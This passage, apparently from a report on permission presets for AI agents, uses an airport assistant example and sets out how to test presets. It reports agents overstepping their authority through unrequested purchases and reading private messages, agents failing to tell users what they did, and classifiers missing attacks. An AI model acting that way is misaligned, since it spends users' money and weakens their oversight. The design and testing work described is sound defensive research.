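Models do not respond to all the relevant features when they are left to judge each case. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one respect. The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was irreversible, but their choices hardly changed when the result was visible to other people. The scenarios covered only a few situations, but the results suggest that a preset should contain a fixed rule about sending instead of leaving it to the agent's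 judgment.

The four categories are still broad, so the following presets narrow them with limits on amounts and recipients.

### Three presets for the airport assistant

The name of each preset states its main effect:

| Action | Never pay or send | Ask before paying or sending | Pay up to $50 a day and message my contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the inbox for trip confirmations | Allow | Allow | Allow |
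| Add the trip to the calendar | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Move a promotional email to the trash | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Message the roommate, as requested | Never | Ask | Allow |
| Book the requested $35 ride | Never | Ask | Allow |
| Add $12 travel insurance | Never | Ask | Allow |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | Never | Ask | Ask |
| Post publicly about the trip | Never | Ask | Ask |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | Never | Never | Ask |
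| Read private messages | Never | Never | Ask |
| Raise its own preset | Never | Never | Never |

The $50 preset asks about the lounge pass because the pass would bring the day's spending to $72.

Names like these are clearer than "cautious" or "autonomous", but a name short enough for a menu has to leave things out. None of the three mentions deletion or private messages, so the menu should list the main exceptions below each name. Yan suggests also showing typical actions that would trigger a prompt and estimating how often prompts would appear.

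Across all 18 actions in Yan's simulated day, "Never pay or send" produces no prompts and blocks all 7 overreach actions, but the traveller has to book the ride and send three messages. "Ask before paying or sending" produces 8 prompts, 4 of them about overreach, and automatically blocks the other 3 overreach actions. The $50 preset produces 6 prompts, all about overreach, but lets the insurance through without a prompt.

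If people answered these prompts as Yan's approve-everything group did, the middle preset would block about 75% of overreach and the $50 preset about 50%. If they answered as the rules group did, the presets would block 61% and 28%. These estimates are rough because a different mix of prompts could change how people respond. The middle preset does better partly because its "never" rules work even when no one is paying attention.

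"Never" rules have a cost, though. In Yan's experiment, the ones that participants wrote also blocked 11 necessary actions.

### Two actions the presets handle badly

With the $50 preset, the agent buys the travel insurance without asking because the ride and the insurance together cost $47. A spending limit caps the traveller's loss but doesn't separate wanted purchases from unwanted ones. A $40 limit would make the agent ask before buying the insurance, but it would also make the agent ask before booking a $45 ride that the traveller had requested.

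A better fix is to apply the allowance only to purchases the user has requested and put other ideas on a list for the user to review later. Models seem able to make this distinction in clear cases. When the instruction no longer included a request for the action, every model Pochampally tested chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often, while human annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. The fix would therefore hold back some unrequested purchases that people would welcome, but they could still approve those from the list.

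The agent making the purchase should not do this check itself. All ten models asked the user less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action, and for one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A separate reviewer avoids that problem, although existing reviewers do poorly when a request is vague.

The inbox search is also a problem because all three presets allow it, but two of them forbid the assistant to read private messages, which an inbox contains. The $50 preset also allows messages to the roommate, so the assistant could tell the roommate what it finds in the inbox.

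Waghmare and Sufi's software guards against such leaks by tracking what an agent has read. Once the agent has read any data, the software requires approval for actions that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. Waghmare and Sufi tested this rule on recorded test runs, including 29 successful attacks that they could link to a specific action. The rule would have triggered a prompt for all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or changes something. Over 1,209 harmless runs, it added only 9 prompts to the simpler rule's 1,895.

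All 11 additional catches came from treating web visits as a possible way for data to leave, so the result may not apply to other kinds of leaks. A reasonable fix for the airport assistant would be to have it search only for messages from airlines, hotels and ride companies, and ask before sending anything in those messages to someone else.

### The default and the hard limits

The default should suit the people who have thought least about what an agent can do. The middle preset is the best candidate. "Never pay or send" would stop the assistant from finishing its first errand, and many people would then switch to whatever setting made it useful. The $50 preset risks money the user has not agreed to risk.

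The middle preset prompts people eight times a day, which could annoy them as Windows Vista's prompts did. It is a good default only if the vendor can reduce that number.

Hard limits need a narrower test than whether an action is dangerous. Of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 58.9% would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, but an assistant with that limit could not find the trip confirmation. Irreversibility is also too broad a test. Waghmare and Sufi's draft list classes 115 of 536 tools as irreversible, and their policy allows an agent to use those tools when the user explicitly authorises it.

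A hard limit makes more sense when almost nobody would want the action or when the action would disable other protections. Examples are an agent sending passwords to strangers, raising its own preset or erasing its own record. Someone will occasionally have a good reason for an action the limit blocks, such as sharing a password with a relative, but they can still do it by hand.

### Fewer decisions, made earlier

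A vendor could cap the number of prompts per week, much as Google kept Chrome's HTTP warnings rare. An assistant that books travel would need to ask more often than a browser, and no study has established how many prompts people will tolerate.

The main risk of a ceiling on prompts arises when a user reaches it. If the software then approved everything, an attacker could get any request approved by triggering enough prompts first. The software should hold the remaining requests instead, but a strict ceiling would then stall work for a user who needs to make many decisions in one week, such as someone planning a wedding. The ceiling is therefore safer as a target that the vendor must meet for typical users, mainly by removing the causes of unnecessary prompts.

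Approving a plan can replace several prompts. Each morning, the assistant could propose a plan for the day, such as booking the ride for up to $40, replying to the dinner host, telling the roommate and inviting the colleague to Monday's meeting. One approval would cover the four necessary actions that cause prompts under the middle preset. The day's total would fall from eight prompts to five, made up of the plan approval and four prompts about things outside the plan.

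However, a plan can leave out important details. "Arrange transport" could cover a taxi or a limousine, so the plan has to state amounts and recipients, and the software has to enforce them. Clear limits like these seem to work well. When Pochampally gave three models a written policy that settled each case, they decided correctly 97% to 100% of the time.

A user who reads the plan also can't tell that the assistant will later misread the flight time. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. A sensible compromise is for the user to approve the plan, then check again just before the first step that would be hard to reverse.

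### Autonomy that expires

Higher autonomy should end automatically, much as Android's one-time permissions do, because a user who accepts more risk under a deadline may not want to accept it permanently. A traveller, for example, might choose the $50 preset for one hectic trip and forget to change it back.

Expiry could bring back the prompts the user was trying to avoid, and people may renew without thinking. Instead of showing a renewal prompt, the software can return to the middle preset and prompt the user only when an action needs approval.

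It also matters when a higher preset expires. Anthropic describes how Nuro, a company that uses Claude Code, runs research agents overnight and reviews their work in the morning. A preset that expired at midnight would stall them. If the preset expired when the task ended, the agents could finish, but reopening an old task should not restore the higher preset.

### A record and an undo

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57.9% of practitioners wanted a lasting log of what an agent had done, and 45.8% wanted to see what it had accessed. The program that carries out the tool calls should write this log, because the agent's own summary is a poor substitute. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could match more than one record. In one version with a reversible action, 12 agents went ahead in at least some runs, and 11 of them told the user in at most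 half of those runs.

A preset can allow more actions without asking if the user can undo them. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. But the option to undo may also encourage agents to act when they should ask. In another version of the same test, four of 13 agents went ahead 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible.

Undo can also destroy later work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that someone else had since edited, they erased that person's changes in every test. Merging the versions kept the later changes if the edits were in separate paragraphs. If both edits affected the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

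*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends explaining what undoing an action would do instead of naming the undo command. For the airport ride, the record could state that cancelling is free until 5:00 AM but that the roommate will already have seen the message. The paper also argues that people affected by an agent's action should be able to challenge it. A customer should be able to get an error corrected without access to the employee's agent.

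### When the agent changes

A preset that was safe for one version of an agent may not be safe for the next. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular combination of model, tools and environment, so the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed.

Vendors update agents so often that a full review each time would be slow and expensive. Feng and colleagues would allow a faster review for minor updates. But even a minor update can matter if it gives the agent a new tool.

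Better agents should need less supervision in some respects. After Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's classifier, the share of synthetic attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7% in tests with the safety company Apollo Research. A vendor could reasonably show fewer prompts that guard against attacks after such an improvement. But resisting attacks better does not make an agent better at predicting what the user wants, such as whether a traveller wants insurance.

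Regrading should therefore change how the software enforces a boundary, not the boundary itself. Otherwise presets could drift, as energy grades did when most washing machines reached an A, until an agent set to "Ask before paying or sending" rarely asked. A vendor that wants to offer more autonomy can add a preset with a new name and let users choose it.

### Who should decide

Users have the strongest claim to decide about their own money and messages, because they know what they want and bear most of the consequences. However, they approve most of what an agent requests, including things they earlier said it should never do. This is a good reason to ask them less often, but it does not show that someone else knows their preferences.

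A reviewing model does not tire, and in Anthropic's experiment it stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. But it judges less consistently when nobody has stated the rules. In Pochampally's tests, rewording a question without changing its meaning shifted one model's rate of choosing to act by 52.5 percentage points. Together with the near-perfect scores on written policies, these results suggest that people should set the rules and models should apply them.

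Providers can test an agent on thousands of cases and fix a weakness for everyone at once, which no user can do. They also benefit when agents interrupt users less often. Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, although the keenest users may have adopted it first. It also says auto mode makes it more practical to leave its models running for hours, and longer runs increase use of the product it sells.

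This interest is a reason for outsiders to test a provider's presets. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, only one included the provider among possible threats. The interest does not make Anthropic's safety results wrong, however. The company stopped charging most subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation, and it still advises people to check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

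Employers are responsible for company and customer data, and one careless setting can expose all of it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Garner Health, a healthcare technology company that gave Claude Code to all 550 employees and connected it to its core systems. Its platform engineering manager found it tedious to maintain lists of approved commands by hand, and most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session. So employers share the provider's interest in speed, while an employee may get the blame if an agent does damage.

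Sometimes no individual user should set an agent's permissions. Michael and Roesner give the example of a customer service agent that works for many people with conflicting goals. If each customer could set its permissions, one of them could use the agent against the others.

These claims are compatible if each party can only add to the restrictions set above it. The provider would set the hard limits, the employer could tighten them for company accounts, and the user would choose a preset within what remained. The reviewing model would apply the resulting limits. This arrangement protects users poorly if the provider can later loosen a preset they have chosen, so any such change should require their consent. Anthropic has promised administrators on its Enterprise plan an email before auto mode becomes their default, but that email would only notify them of the change, not ask for their consent.

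## How to test whether a preset protects people

The estimate that the middle airport preset would block about 75% of overreach assumes that travellers would keep the preset and answer its prompts as Yan's participants did. A vendor can test both assumptions, but the result depends heavily on what the vendor counts.

### What to count

A test needs at least five outcomes, because a poor preset can do well on any one of them:

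| Outcome | How to count it | How a poor preset could still do well |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions carried out | All of them, whether the user approved them or the preset let them run | It blocks nearly everything |
| Required tasks completed | The share of requested tasks that the agent finishes | It allows everything |
| Prompts and time per week | Including the time people spend on settings | It never asks |
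| Correct predictions | How often users know in advance whether the agent will act, ask or stop | It is simple but unsafe |
| Moves to laxer settings | The share of users who switch preset or add broad exceptions | It is already so lax that nobody needs to switch |

Yan deliberately reported how much overreach was blocked and how many required actions were completed as separate measures. A browser game shows why both are needed. In scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. So about two fifths of the players who caught every threat also obstructed the agent's ordinary work.

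### Measures that can mislead

A preset changes which requests reach the user, so the user's approval rate can rise as protection improves. If a "never" rule blocks the worst requests, the user sees only the milder ones and reasonably approves a larger share.

The number of blocked actions is no better as a measure of protection. Anthropic reports that automatic review blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. The figure does not show how many of those blocks were correct.

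Satisfaction depends on what people have noticed. If someone had surveyed Matt Robb before the buyer reached his house, he might have said he was satisfied.

Feeling in control could even make people less careful. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Brandimarte and colleagues in which some participants could choose which of their survey answers would be published. Those participants disclosed more sensitive information. The experiment did not involve agents, but it gives vendors a reason to distrust high ratings for control, like those Yan's participants gave all three designs.

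### Can people predict what the agent will do?

In the first and least expensive test, researchers show people the preset menu exactly as it appears in the product, then a list of a dozen specific actions. For each action, participants say whether the agent will go ahead, ask first or refuse. Someone who guesses at random will get about a third right.

The test actions should include awkward cases, such as the $12 insurance that fits within a $50 allowance, or a search that opens an email from the bank. The test should also score the two kinds of mistake separately, because an unexpected prompt is mildly annoying, while a person who expects a prompt that never comes has lost a protection they were counting on.

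The correct answers should come from running the agent, not from its help pages. If they came from the help pages, a participant who expected "Needs approval" to produce a prompt before Claude drafted an email would have scored a point, even though no prompt appeared.

This test can reveal a misleading name within a day or two. It doesn't measure what people will do when a prompt appears, and people who pass may have forgotten the rules a month later.

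### A simulated task with a rare danger

Next, researchers randomly assign people to presets and have them supervise an agent through a realistic task that includes planted actions in which the agent oversteps its authority. These actions need to be rare, because a test full of dangers will probably make a preset look safer than it is. In the browser game, about 34% of the commands were threats, and players caught roughly two thirds of them. In Anthropic's experiment, participants caught the single planted command only 13.6% of the time. The game also warned players about threats, which may explain part of the gap.

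Showing participants dangerous requests at a realistic rate is impractical. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each participant answers 50, only one participant in 20 will see a dangerous request, so collecting 530 responses to danger would take 10,600 people. Planting one dangerous request among each participant's 50 is a workable compromise. It makes danger 20 times too common, but participants can't learn this because each sees only one dangerous request.

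The choice of planted action also affects the results. Players of the browser game missed 12% of obviously destructive commands but 35% of those that went beyond the task's scope, for example by reading stored passwords. They approved one harmless-looking command, "npm run analyze", 65% of the time, although a log just above the prompt showed that it would send data to an outside server. Researchers should therefore draw each participant's action at random from a varied pool. They should also record refusals of harmless actions, since players blocked 45% of requests to delete a folder of files that the project could rebuild.

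The result should count every planted action, including those that the preset blocks or allows without a prompt. Comparing only the actions that reached the user would distort the result, as it did for the approval rates in Yan's rules group.

Because this test assigns presets at random, it can show whether a preset changes how much overreach goes ahead in a first session. It provides little evidence about people with their own money at stake, or about people who have used the agent for a month.

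### Planting a danger fairly

Approving the planted action must do nothing, as in Anthropic's experiment and Yan's simulation.

Consent is harder, because people who know exactly what the researchers are measuring will look for it. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of AI-written phishing messages, took the most open approach and told participants beforehand that the messages were fictional. This was fair to them and worked for a study of how convincing the messages seemed, but it would not suit a study of whether people notice a danger while doing something else. The researchers checked the generated messages only informally, after data collection, so participants saw unscreened messages. A fixed set of planted requests, reviewed in advance, avoids that risk.

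Yan's consent page described a study of working with an AI assistant, stated what the study would record and told people they could leave at any time. At the end, participants saw a list of the actions that had gone ahead. The study had no formal ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. A company that plants dangers in its tests has less excuse for skipping that review.

A fair version would state on the consent page that some requests may be tests. Afterwards, researchers would explain which request they had planted and let people withdraw their data. Participants' pay should not depend on catching the danger, and an employer should never see an individual's result.

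Planting fake requests in someone's real work requires stricter rules. The user should have agreed to occasional tests, and the software should reveal each one as soon as the user answers. Otherwise, a developer who refuses a fake command might spend hours investigating an attack that never happened. Learning about a test may make the user more alert afterward, so only the first planted request measures ordinary vigilance.

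### How many people a test needs

Suppose a vendor hopes that a new prompt will raise the share of planted dangers that people catch from 13.6%, the rate among Anthropic's testers, to 20%. The usual standards are a 5% significance level, meaning that a test of two equally good prompts would wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, and 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

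n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power. With p₁ = 0.136 and p₂ = 0.20,

n = 7.84 × (0.1175 + 0.1600) / 0.0041 ≈ 530.

The two groups together need about 1,060 people, almost exactly the number Anthropic recruited for its whole experiment. Detecting a rise half as large, to 16.8%, would take many more, about 1,970 people per group. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, the vendor has to recruit a quarter more.

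The formula assumes that each person sees one planted action, so that every response is independent. This keeps the analysis simple, but a catch rate of 13.6% could then mean either that about one person in seven catches every danger or that everyone catches about one danger in seven. In the first case, most users get no protection from their own reviewing.

Planting several dangers per person would separate these possibilities, and it would take fewer people. The saving is smaller than it seems, because a careless person tends to be careless each time. With m planted actions per person and a correlation of ρ between one person's responses, the number of responses needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For three actions and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1.6, and each group needs

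530 × 1.6 / 3 ≈ 280 people.

People may already be suspicious by the time they see the second and third planted dangerous actions. The best compromise may be to use the first action for the main comparison and the later ones only to study differences between people.

### Janus and simulated users

Recruiting a thousand people for every design would be slow, so researchers have begun to compare designs with simulated users first. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) is the main framework for this, and it is public. Janus-Core is an agent system that lets researchers plug in different ways of managing permissions, and Janus-Harness runs the evaluations automatically.

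The problem Brigham and colleagues set out to study includes requests that no attacker sent. Their example is an email asking an agent to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell.

Researchers built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and tested them in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user answering their questions. User input significantly strengthened privacy and security in some conditions, and help from an AI model could reduce the effort of deciding. No assistant was best in every context, and the results depended on whether the simulation included realistic behaviour such as permission fatigue. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule, and according to Yan, the evaluation showed that a rule suited to one case may not fit a later one.

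A framework like this is good for comparing the mechanics of designs, since researchers test every design with the same scenarios and the same answers. They cannot use it to learn how quickly people tire, because they have to decide how a simulated user behaves.

Language models that play the user are an imperfect substitute for people in these tests because they behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. It scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its behaviour, success rate and ratings of the agent matched those of people. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

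The simulated users were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake they tended to change approach quietly instead of objecting. They also rated the agent too generously. In an example from *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), a simulated user who wanted a logo and banner for a YouTube channel was about equally positive towards an agent that delivered the files and one that delivered only prompts for making them. Simulated users this easy to please are poor substitutes for people who are supposed to notice overreach.

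The choice of simulator can also change the result. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. That is more than the 6.4-point improvement in the sample-size example. Simulated users were also a worse match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so testing a preset only on simulated users could miss its failures for some groups.

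Security decisions are the closest match to what a preset test needs. Li and colleagues checked whether twelve models could reproduce 30 findings from studies of people's security and privacy attitudes and behaviour. The models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100, and newer or larger ones were not reliably better. Some set-ups scored above 95 on particular behaviour tests, which sounds much more promising than it is. The score for behaviour rises with the size of the simulated effect, whatever its size in people. If 70% of simulated people disclose something on a casual website and 50% on a formal one, the ratio is 1.4 and the score is

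50 + 50 × ln(1.4) / ln(100) ≈ 54.

A score above 95 requires a ratio of more than 63. A simulation with that score got the direction right but probably exaggerated the effect enormously. Li and colleagues also left out findings that depend on tracking behaviour over time, so their benchmark doesn't measure habituation.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, found that models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. Preset tests often depend on such changes, for instance from "ask before paying" to "ask after paying". The researchers recommend checking simulated participants against real ones for every new application. Newer models may simulate people better, but a vendor would have to show this for each use.

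A much cruder simulation is safer to interpret, because it makes no claim about psychology. One simulated user approves every prompt, and another always answers correctly. For the airport presets, the results would be:

| Preset | Overreach blocked if the user approves everything | Overreach blocked if the user is always right |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay or send | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Ask before paying or sending | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
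| Pay up to $50 a day and message my contacts | 0 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

The first column shows how much protection is left when the user is completely inattentive, and the gap between the columns shows how much depends on the user. Results for real people will fall somewhere between the two columns, and only a test with people can show where.

### Several weeks of real use

The vendor can give a preset that passes the earlier tests to a random selection of real users, while others keep the current default. Hard limits stay on for everyone, and someone outside the product team should be able to stop the trial early. If colleagues share an agent or its settings, the vendor should assign presets by team, because one person's preset would otherwise affect another's results.

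The trial has to last weeks, since prompts can become routine and people keep adding exceptions. It should also count people in the group they were first assigned to, even if they later change their settings. Suppose 1,000 people get a cautious preset and 400 of them switch to full autonomy. If 1% of those who stay and 5% of those who switch are harmed, that makes 26 people. Another 1,000 people get a moderate preset, all of them keep it, and 20 are harmed. Comparing only the people who kept their preset would show half the rate of harm under the cautious one (1% against 2%), although assigning it led to more harm.

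Harm is hard to find because users may not notice it. Reviewers can examine a random sample of sessions from both groups, not just those that a safety system has flagged. If a model grades the sessions, it should be a different model from the one that reviewed the actions, which would tend to miss the same dangers again. The software can also ask users about particular actions soon afterwards, as in experience sampling.

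This test gives the best evidence of whether a preset reduces harm in practice, but serious harm may be too rare to measure. By the same formula, detecting a fall from 2 harmed users in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 would take about 23,500 people per group. A large provider can run a test that large, but a university or small company usually cannot and would have to rely on more common outcomes, such as milder overreach or the first planted request.

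### Monitoring after release

After the trial, the vendor can track the same outcomes among all its users. It can spot some warning signs without judging whether anyone was harmed. For example, the growing use of rules that let Claude Code run commands without asking was a reason to doubt that the old default suited its users. Monitoring will miss people who give up on the agent and switch to another company's.

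Without a comparison group, monitoring cannot show what caused a change. Harm might rise because a preset has weakened, attackers have improved, or people have started giving the agent harder work. Keeping a small random group of users on the previous version for a while would help separate these explanations, provided that version has no known serious flaw.

Testers should also repeat the planted-danger tests after each update, including some cases the vendor has never seen. After Anthropic strengthened its classifier against attacks from Apollo Research, Apollo tested it again on a separate set. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An average would have hidden the new misses, which matter to anyone who relied on the old behaviour.

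### Who should run the tests

Providers have to run the field trials, because only they can assign presets and see what happens across their products. Outsiders should help design the trials and check the results. Michael and Roesner studied five closed-source commercial agents and had to infer their internal rules from how the agents behaved. An independent tester needs access to the software's logs, notice of which version is running and the right to publish unwelcome results.

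Yan's study is a good model for publication. Yan registered the outcomes and exclusions before collecting the main data, then released the prompts, the analysis code and participants' records with names removed. A provider cannot publish private sessions, but it can publish the test design, the number of people in each group, the planted actions once it has retired them, and the rate of wrongly blocked actions.

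The report should also state how often attacks might still succeed when none succeeded in the test. If n independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Trajectory Labs, which kept its scenarios hidden from Anthropic, ran 720 attacks on each Claude model in auto mode, and all of them failed. That suggests an upper limit of about 0.4%. But the attacks were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each. If repeats of a scenario always end the same way, the test produced only 72 independent results, and the limit is about 4%.

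### When to change or withdraw a preset

A provider should decide before a test which results would make it act, because it will be tempted to explain away a bad result afterwards. The following rules are a starting point, and the one-in-ten threshold is a judgement, not a finding:

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent does something the preset or a hard limit forbids | Suspend the preset or the tool at once and tell the people affected |
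| The preset causes more serious harm than the current default, or the test cannot rule out an unacceptable rise | Do not make it the default, or restore the old one |
| Harm falls, but the agent completes fewer required tasks | Narrow the rules that block them |
| More than one user in ten expects a prompt where the agent acts alone | Add the prompt, or rename the preset and ask its users to choose again |
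| Many users leave for a laxer setting | Remove unnecessary prompts or offer a setting in between |
| An update makes the agent miss dangers it used to catch | Withdraw the update until the vendor has fixed it |

For the second rule, the provider has to set a margin in advance, such as one extra harmed user in 10,000, because a test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. Yan set no such margin for required actions, so did not claim that the three designs were equally good at allowing them.

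When a preset is withdrawn, the software should move its users to a stricter one, explain why and let them pick again. The stricter preset may interrupt their work, but a laxer one would give the agent powers they never agreed to.
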